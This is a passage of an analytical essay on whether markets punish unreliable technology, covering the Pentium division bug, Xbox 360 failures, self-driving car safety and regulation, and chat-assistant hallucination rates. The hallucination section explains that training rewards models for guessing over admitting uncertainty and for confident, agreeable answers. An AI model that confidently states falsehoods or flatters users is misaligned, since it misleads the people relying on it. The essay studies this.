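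### The missing entries in the Pentium's table

Intel released the Pentium in 1993. It divided numbers about twice as fast as the previous chip, the 486, using a method that resembles long division. In ordinary long division, each digit of the answer has to be right before you move on to the next. The Pentium allowed negative digits, so it could guess a digit that was slightly too high and correct it at the next step. The decimal equivalent would be reaching 48 by guessing 5 tens and then −2 units. The chip worked in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2.

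The chip estimated each digit of the quotient by looking up the first few binary digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far in a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0. Later digits can correct a slightly wrong estimate, but a 0 in place of a 2 leaves a remainder too large for them to correct.

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuits under a microscope, finds that Intel had actually left out 16 entries, 11 of which had no effect. Intel blamed a script that dropped entries while copying the table into the chip. The study's explanation, a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end, is more convincing because it matches the pattern of missing entries.

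A division reached one of the bad entries only after a run of unlikely intermediate results. According to Gwennap's December 1994 trade newsletter assessment, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, the riskiest divisors were numbers very slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or those numbers multiplied by a power of two. Anyone could see the error by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 in a spreadsheet and multiplying the result by 3,145,727. The answer should be the original number, but a faulty Pentium gave 4,195,579.

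### Why Intel and IBM disagreed about the risk

Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers, estimated that it could happen as often as once every 24 days. IBM Research (1994) explains the assumptions behind both figures.

| | Intel | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a division is wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
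| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel assumed that all numbers were equally likely. IBM objected that ordinary arithmetic produces risky divisors far more often than chance would. For example, computers can't store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, called such numbers "bruised integers". IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was risky and that dividing by a risky one would give a wrong answer one time in 100,000, or one error in 100 million divisions overall. According to the Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, Pratt found error rates from one in 40 billion for random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs.

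The number of divisions accounts for much more of the gap than the error rate does. IBM assumed that a user's spreadsheet spent 15 minutes a day recalculating, at about 4,700 divisions a second. Gwennap pointed out that most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second and mostly repeat divisions of the same numbers. With IBM's error rate and Intel's figure of 1,000 divisions a day, the average user would encounter an error about once in 270 years.

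Gwennap thought IBM's error rate was an extreme upper bound, because it left out whole numbers, which are very common and can't cause the error directly. He considered Intel's estimate reasonable for ordinary users, though perhaps a little optimistic. But some engineers' programs could perform 100 million divisions a day, which would produce a wrong result every three months even at Intel's error rate.

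IBM's assumptions also imply about 4,000 errors a day for every 100,000 users. More than 80% of errors fell beyond the sixth digit, so most would have gone unnoticed, but careful users might still have caught several hundred a day. Few users reported any. Flynn (1994) reported in *Intel Facing a General Fear of Its Pentium Chip* that a New York bank, a multimedia company and physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory blamed wrong results on the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* concludes that only one person apparently noticed the fault in actual use.

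### Intel's replacement offers

In October 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel's testers had found the error several months earlier, and the company had begun correcting the design without telling its customers. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed computer magazines and others, and a trade newspaper published the story on November 7.

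Intel then offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. It tried to talk ordinary users out of a replacement, and required a $400 deposit to make sure people returned the old chip. Gwennap expected this program to cost less than $10 million. He estimated that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million faulty chips, and that replacing them all at about $250 each would cost more than $1 billion.

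Customers were furious that Intel claimed to know their needs better than they did. On December 12, IBM (1994) announced that it had stopped shipping Pentium computers and would replace faulty chips for free. It also said it would resume shipments to any customer who asked. IBM had helped develop a rival chip, the PowerPC, and sold few Pentium machines, so it was not a neutral judge. According to The Moscow Times' *Computer Industry Split Over Controversial Chip*, Microsoft kept buying Pentium computers for its own use, and Gateway 2000, then their largest seller, kept selling them.

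On December 20, Intel (1994) apologized and offered a free replacement to any owner who asked, at any time during the computer's life. Intel set aside $475 million to cover replacements and unsold faulty chips. Its profit for the quarter fell to $372 million, from $594 million a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Takes $475-Million Earnings Hit* (1995).

Few people took up the offer. *Despite Furor, Most Keep Their Pentium Chips* (Hill, 1995) reported industry estimates that at most 1% to 3% of consumers wanted a new chip, although consumers owned more than two thirds of the 5.5 million faulty machines. Big companies were replacing the chips in about 25% of their machines. By these figures, companies had asked for roughly 450,000 chips and consumers for no more than about 110,000. Companies had more to fear from a wrong calculation, but replacement was also easier for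 them, since they could have a technician change the chip on site, while most consumers had to do it themselves or take the computer to a service center.

Sales also held up despite the public uproar. Intel told reporters that Pentium shipments had doubled from the third quarter of 1994 to the fourth, according to The Moscow Times' *Minor Chip Flaw Major Cost for Intel*. Some of that growth was bound to happen with a new chip at Christmas, and Gwennap noted that some businesses had put off their purchases.

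### The Xbox 360's red lights

Microsoft launched the Xbox 360 in November 2005. When its hardware failed, the console would not run and usually flashed three red lights on the front, a fault players named the Red Ring of Death. The usual explanation is that repeated heating and cooling cracked electrical connections inside the machine, though Microsoft gave no explanation at the time. Robbie Bach, who ran the division responsible, admitted in July 2007 that repairs were running "at a rate too high for our liking" but declined to identify the faults, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Xbox 360 Repairs Will Cost Microsoft 1B* (2007).

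Published failure rates varied widely:

| Estimate | Failure rate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, by February 2008 | About 5% | Company statement |
| Retailers, by February 2008 | Nearly 30% | Retailers' claims |
| SquareTrade, February 2008 | 16.4% | 171 claims on 1,040 warranties |
| SquareTrade, 2009 | 23.7% within two years | About 2,500 consoles under warranty |

The figures from Microsoft and the retailers come from BetaNews' *Report claims Xbox 360 failure rate is 16 percent* (2008). SquareTrade, which sold extended warranties, had less reason to overstate or understate the failure rate and used a defined sample. Rainier (2008), in *SquareTrade Report Confirms 16% Xbox 360 Failure Rate*, quotes the company as saying that customers bought the 1,040 warranties between April and July 2007. Their consoles were therefore less than a year old when SquareTrade counted the claims.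 According to The Register's *Xbox 360 console failure rate forecast at 16.4%* (2008), SquareTrade expected the rate to rise because many of the failures came from overheating.

GameSpot's *Xbox 360 failure rate 23.7%, PS3 10%, Wii 2.7%* reports the later study, which followed consoles for longer and compared the Xbox 360 with Sony's PlayStation 3 and Nintendo's Wii. With samples of this size, chance variation is only about two percentage points either way, but people who buy warranties may not be typical. They might buy them because they expect heavy use, which would make the estimate too high. But Microsoft repaired the red-light fault for free, so some owners probably never contacted SquareTrade. SquareTrade thought its figure might be too low for this reason, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Xbox 360 Least Reliable Console, Report Finds*. Without the red-light failures, the Xbox 360's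 rate was 11.7%, close to the PlayStation 3's.

### Microsoft's billion-dollar warranty

The Xbox 360's original warranty lasted 90 days. Microsoft extended it to a year in North America in December 2006, and extended cover for the red-light fault to three years worldwide on July 5, 2007. Microsoft (2007) promised to pay for repairs and shipping, and expected this to cost between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion. It also agreed to reimburse owners who had already paid for repairs. Microsoft eventually recorded a charge of $1.06 billion, which also covered returns and unsold stock.

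By the end of June 2007, Microsoft had shipped 11.6 million consoles, 400,000 fewer than its target, according to Beyond3D's *In response to concerns over 'Red Ring of Death,' Microsoft extends XBox*. The charge therefore came to about $91 per console shipped. The failures may have contributed to the shortfall, but Microsoft sold tens of millions more consoles before it stopped making them in 2016. Some of those sales resulted from the fault. One owner wrote on a Microsoft blog that he had bought a second Xbox 360 while his first was away for repair.

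The warranty made the console's unreliability matter much less to buyers. Suppose a buyer would lose $400 if he had to replace a dead console himself, but only $50 worth of enjoyment if he had to wait three weeks for a free repair (both figures are invented). By SquareTrade's estimates, an Xbox 360 was 13.7 percentage points more likely to fail within two years than a PlayStation 3. That extra risk would cost him about $55 without a warranty but only about $7 with one, so a slight preference for the Xbox's games would outweigh it. In practice the three-year warranty covered only the red-light fault, which accounted for about half of all failures.

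### Visible and silent failures

The adoption rule helps explain why the Pentium error caused so much alarm, even though it was much rarer than the Xbox failures. Xbox owners knew when their consoles had failed, and the failure did no further damage, whereas a wrong number from a Pentium looked like any other, and its owner might use it to design a part or value an investment.

He also could not easily find out his own success rate. *The Pentium Problem* notes that users could tell whether the chip had affected a large calculation only by repeating the whole calculation on another computer. In the adoption rule, this makes m, the cost of checking, enormous. Without such checks, the user had to rely on someone else's estimate. If one wrong result would cost him $1 million, his expected loss was $37 a year by Intel's estimate and about $15 million a year by IBM's. Users face the same difficulty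 when a language model presents a falsehood as fact.

Gwennap's comparison with other computer faults supports this explanation. He estimated that a Pentium chip as a whole failed once every 200 years on average, and a typical amount of memory once every 700 years. Windows programs probably failed every few days. Users tolerated all of these failures, but most of them crashed the machine, so people knew something had gone wrong.

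But silence can't be the whole explanation. Some early versions of Intel's 386 chip made unpredictable mistakes in multiplication, which should have been at least as worrying. Intel sold those chips with a label restricting them to simpler software, and the problem was soon forgotten. The Pentium's error was hard to notice in normal use but easy to demonstrate. Anyone who typed in the right numbers saw the wrong answer every time, and the Pentium engineer Ken Shoemaker thought this was why the outcry grew so large.

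### Games, rivals and the handling of the news

Buyers had other reasons to accept the Xbox's failures. A reviewer who had owned one since its launch called its reliability a joke in ITPro Today's *Latest Xbox 360 reliability study* (2009), but said it had the best games and the best online network of any console. Some of those games did not run on any other console. An owner who switched to a PlayStation had to buy new games and might no longer be able to play online with friends. Microsoft also needed to keep these owners, because it relied on game sales to make its console business profitable.

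Pentium buyers were less tied to the product, since they could keep using a 486 or wait a few weeks for a corrected chip. But they had few good alternatives at the same speed, and Gwennap doubted that any of them had fewer bugs.

Hill concluded that Intel's "imperious attitude" was what had angered most consumers. The low return rate supports him, because more consumers would have accepted a free chip if they had seriously doubted their results. *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem*, an editorial in Microprocessor Report, the newsletter that ran Gwennap's article, argued that users might have believed Intel's estimate if the company had disclosed the error itself.

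Microsoft was hardly more candid. About two weeks before it announced the charge, one of its vice presidents told a newspaper that "we don't have a high defect rate", according to Warranty Week (2007). But Microsoft could more easily decide whom to compensate. Three red lights showed that a console had failed, so it could repair those machines and leave the rest alone. Almost every Pentium sold contained the error, and nobody could tell which owners it would harm. Intel had to either offer everyone a replacement or decide who needed one, and customers resented having Intel make that decision.

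## Self-driving cars

The self-driving car industry provides the best modern evidence that the market drives out unsafe AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by comparing four American companies. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expanded cautiously and has the best safety record and the most successful service. Cruise, a General Motors company, was more aggressive and less safe, and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had a "notoriously lax safety culture" and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, and they leave open how much that will hurt its business. They conclude that success has been closely tied to safety, and that safety helped cause it.

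Carlsmith expected self-driving cars to be "quite safe" by the time they were common. He thought they might even be too safe, if companies held them back while less safe human drivers stayed on the road.

### Uber's fatal crash

Uber tested its self-driving cars with an employee behind the wheel. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and so failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. It relied on the employee to take over, but she was watching a television show on her phone.

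Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. Uber stopped testing everywhere, then resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash contributed to that decision, but Uber was also losing a lot of money during the pandemic and had no driverless service to sell. Customers had little influence on the decision because few had ever been offered a ride in one of the cars.

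### Cruise's lost permit

Cruise got much further. In August 2023 California regulators allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines. On October 2 a car driven by a human hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

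Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing the rest, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger and the misleading account of the accident. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and blamed the cost and growing competition.

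There is little sign that riders stopped using Cruise before it lost its permit. Officials removed it from the market, and they may have punished its lack of candor as much as its driving. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Cruise's experience is consistent with her view that openness matters, but it doesn't show how the public would react to a death.

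### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo had 3,871 cars in June 2026 and offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The company says it provides more than half a million trips a week (Freedom Bunker, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026), about twice as many as in April 2025. There is still only about one Waymo for every 77,000 registered vehicles in the United States, so driverless cars are not yet common enough to test Carlsmith's prediction.

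Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. Its researchers explained their method in a 2025 paper that covered 56.7 million driverless miles. They counted the crashes that Waymo had to report to federal regulators, regardless of fault, and compared them with police records of human crashes in the same cities. They left out freeways, gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drove most, and raised the human injury figures to account for crashes not reported to police. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

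Waymo employees found its cars safer than human drivers, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses did too. The choice of comparison group may matter more than who did the analysis. The human figures include drunk drivers and teenagers, whereas a robotaxi often replaces a sober professional. But taxi drivers are unlikely to be five times safer than average, so Waymo's cars are probably safer than them too.

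Nobody can yet be as confident about deaths. According to NPR, Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding two million a week. At that pace it would have reached about 240 million by mid-November 2026, and the true figure is higher because its fleet has grown. At the average American rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over that distance. If deaths happened at random, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of driving that far without a death.

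The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because more of its cars were on the road.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's good average record has not prevented it from repeating certain dangerous mistakes. Since December 2025 it has filed five recalls, all for software:

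| Recall | Fault | Attempt to fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Most known violations came after the fix |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | Waymo limited driving in bad weather, and paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Cars returned to freeways in July and entered construction zones again |
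| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Waymo was still working on a fix when it filed the recall |
| November 2026 | Handling hand signals at intersections badly | Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6 |

Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) points out that Waymo owns all of its cars, so it could change their software immediately. This removes the delay that left so many of Microsoft's customers open to worms, but it helps only if the new software works. Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, once while a student was still in the road. On November 9, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began examining whether the school bus fix was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles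 over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than six.

California's DMV blocked Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after incidents in construction zones. Waymo had opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025 and paused it the following May, after seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. One passenger told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it, and that he thought he was going to die. On November 5, 2026, after the service had resumed, three Waymos entered a closed section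 of Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

On November 11 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states but kept its service on ordinary streets. The company said there had been no collision or injuries on Route 101.

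The DMV had good reason not to judge Waymo by its average crash rate. The published comparison covered surface streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways, where mistakes happen at higher speeds. Waymo's good record elsewhere also does nothing to protect a construction crew. But if Waymo is as safe on freeways as it is in cities, the ban moves some passengers into more dangerous human-driven cars, which is the kind of excessive caution that Carlsmith thought possible.

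### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla sells a less autonomous product to far more people. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and highways, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) reports that active subscriptions, including people who paid upfront, rose from 1.04 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.74 million a year later. More than three quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with FSD.

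A supervising driver prevents many of the software's mistakes from becoming crashes. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 10,000 miles. Without supervision, it would crash fifty times as often as the average driver. If an alert driver catches 99% of the mistakes, the car will crash once every million miles, half as often as the average driver. If the driver catches only 90%, it will crash five times as often as the average driver.

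In the adoption rule, the driver's attention is part of m, the cost of checking. Drivers can easily stop watching the road, just as people can stop checking code written by AI. Uber's employee in Tempe was paid to watch and still failed to. Better software may make such lapses more likely. If the software in the example improved tenfold but its bored driver caught only half of the mistakes, there would be a crash every 200,000 miles, five times as many as with the worse software and an alert driver.

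Customers usually want less checking, so the market can push a company toward weaker supervision. NHTSA pushed for stronger supervision in December 2023, when Tesla recalled more than two million American cars because Autopilot, its older and simpler system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla is adding camera monitoring to 2.74 million cars in China for a similar reason, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Issues Biggest Ever Recall In China* (2026). But in the notes for the new version of FSD that it began releasing in November 2026, Tesla promises "decreasing strictness" of driver monitoring in the faster driving modes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla also claims in the notes that drivers need to make critical interventions 25 times less often, a figure that comes only from the company.

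### Investigations and the Miami verdict

NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's FSD copes with sun glare, fog and dust since October 2024. In March 2026 it moved to a more serious stage of the investigation, which covers 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the agency had found nine relevant incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla updated the system after that death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. The agency also suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had hidden other crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still asking Tesla for information in July.

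A second investigation began in October 2025 into traffic violations such as running red lights. It started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). These counts show that specific faults persisted while sales grew, but not whether FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because Tesla's customers have used it for billions of miles.

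Courts have been slower still. In April 2019 a driver using Autopilot in Florida bent down to find his phone, and his Tesla hit a parked car at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla was still appealing in November 2026. It blames the driver's recklessness, as Curley reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), while the victims' side argues that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety.

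The $243 million verdict is small for Tesla's business, though large for a single crash. If half of FSD's users pay the American price of $99 a month, Tesla collects that much from them in less than three months. Not every such case will succeed. After a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by flooring the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

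### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla has sold far fewer unsupervised rides than Waymo. By the end of September 2026, its robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles unsupervised, eight times as many as three months earlier, according to Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026). Waymo was covering that distance every week in 2025. A fleet with the average human crash rate would have about four police-reported crashes in two million miles, too few for a useful comparison with human drivers.

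On September 3 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to its service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla had properly certified that the car met federal safety standards. Tesla did not need approval first, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Hours After Austin Launch* quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought a dispute over the standards could take regulators "years to resolve" while Tesla's cars stayed on the road. In October NHTSA was also reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones.

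### Buyers or officials

Regulation played a larger role in the self-driving car industry than the "small but helpful role" Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They themselves call Cruise's lost license a big part of the reason it fell behind Waymo. Officials stopped Uber's tests in Arizona, Cruise's taxis in San Francisco and Waymo's freeway rides in California. People were still buying rides from Cruise and Waymo when officials acted.

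Riders were badly placed to do this filtering themselves because they could not easily compare crash rates and many of the people in danger were outside the car, as in the early years of the automobile. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes a survey in which more than 60% of Americans said they were afraid of self-driving vehicles. Even if they refuse to ride in a Waymo, they can't choose whether one drives past their children's school bus.

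Four companies are also too few to establish that safety brought success. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and few rivals could afford to test for so long before earning much. Google's money could explain both Waymo's safety and its lead. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that companies take the threat of losing a license into account, so regulation and the market worked together. Waymo's lead over Tesla in driverless rides also supports them, since a car without a supervisor has to be much more reliable. But Tesla's supervised driving, for which American customers need no special permit, gained 700,000 users in a year while two federal investigations were open.

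Under rules California adopted in April 2026, police can cite a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can restrict part of a service instead of suspending all of it, as it did with Waymo. Tesla avoided a license suspension in the state by dropping misleading "Autopilot" terms from its marketing, according to a Fox Business headline.

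## Chat assistants that state falsehoods

OpenAI needed no permit to release ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone could try it for free. ChatGPT is a chat assistant, a service that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce more text like it. All such assistants sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. More than a billion people now use them anyway, so the claim that nobody wants unreliable AI is false in its simplest form. It is less clear whether these people accept the errors, fail to notice them or rarely lose much from them.

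### How fast use grew

According to OpenAI announcements collected in ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion by September 2026. A little over 100 million of them use a paid version, including employees whose companies pay for it. About eleven in twelve users therefore use the free version, so they only have to think the answers are worth their time.

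Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes to that question grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September, which implies a rise from about 6% to 10%. When the bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", the share jumped to about 18%. Poleg, who publishes charts of the series, warns that the jump reflects the new wording rather than a rush to adopt AI.

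On the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, while 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of AI and count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the firms using AI at the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. In another survey that Allen cites, about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some may have done so without their employer's knowledge.

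### Why language models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a large collection of text, which rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's name gives no clue to his birthday, so any date looks equally plausible. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

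They also prove, more generally, that a model's rate of false statements when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones. Writing is harder because the model has to avoid every plausible falsehood, while sorting requires only a yes or no about a single statement.

Developers use the second stage, post-training, partly to reduce hallucinations, but they compare their models on tests that resemble school exams. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives only partial credit. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and a correct answer earns one point. Its expected scores are:

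Guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

"I don't know": 0

On such a test, guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6.0.

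Their threshold t equals the break-even success rate. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and checking and silence are both worth zero, the adoption rule gives a break-even rate of t. The usual tests set the loss L at zero, so the break-even rate is also zero. The model that scores highest on these tests is therefore the one that would suit a user who loses nothing by believing a falsehood.

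This proves that guessing raises test scores, but not that the tests are the main reason hallucinations persist. A company could penalize false answers in its own training even if other people's tests reward guessing. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, which employed three of the four authors and wrote none of the ten tests.

Users' tastes may be partly to blame. In post-training, developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answers these raters prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them. If customers have the same tastes, competition for customers could make assistants less reliable, the opposite of what the claim about unreliable AI predicts.

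The same paper describes a mathematical proof that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs. The proof sets no minimum hallucination rate for the questions people actually ask, so it doesn't rule out hallucinations becoming rare.

### How often chat assistants are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

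The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that 31% of all answers had serious problems with sources and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

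The 20% figure is the most relevant one here, because an answer can be true and still name the wrong newspaper as its source. It is not quite a hallucination rate, since it includes outdated facts that may once have been correct. It is also old for this industry, as OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026 and again in August.

The newest results for ChatGPT come from OpenAI. In May, Peters reported in The Verge that, according to the company, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. In August, OpenAI replaced that model with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and GPT-5.6 Luna for everyone else. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, Sol gave about 68% fewer responses containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did,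 and Luna made 62% fewer errors.

A user cannot work out from these percentages how often the assistant is wrong. A 68% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 6.4% or from 2% to 0.64%. Multiplying the May and August results would not give the total improvement either, because OpenAI counted false claims in May and responses containing errors in August. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 50 claims has a 39% chance. A company can therefore reduce the share of responses with errors just by making responses shorter. OpenAI says the August version of Sol gives "more focused answers", so brevity may account for some of the improvement.

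Rates from different tests are hard to compare for other reasons too. One test may have harder questions or stricter judges than another, or may not let the model search the web. Legal research products look up real documents before answering, yet they still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and others, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They could still be more reliable than the news assistants, which had a rate of 20%, because legal questions may be much harder.

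Comparing results from the same test is more informative. In February 2025 the BBC found significant problems in 51% of chat assistants' answers to questions about its own news, and in the later study the figure had fallen to 37%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

### What users know about the errors

Many people use AI without trusting it. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of respondents therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

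Distrust doesn't always make people careful. In the same survey, 66% of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes. These figures are self-reported and presumably leave out mistakes nobody noticed.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of the few Americans who got news from chat assistants said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. A third found it hard to tell what was true.

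Users seem to know that assistants make mistakes but not which answers are wrong. A false answer looks just like a true one, as a wrong quotient from a faulty Pentium looked like a right one. According to CTV News, OpenAI says people use its products more deeply as they gain confidence in them. That may be right, but users can gain confidence because the answers are good or because they never discovered that some were bad.

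### Invented court citations

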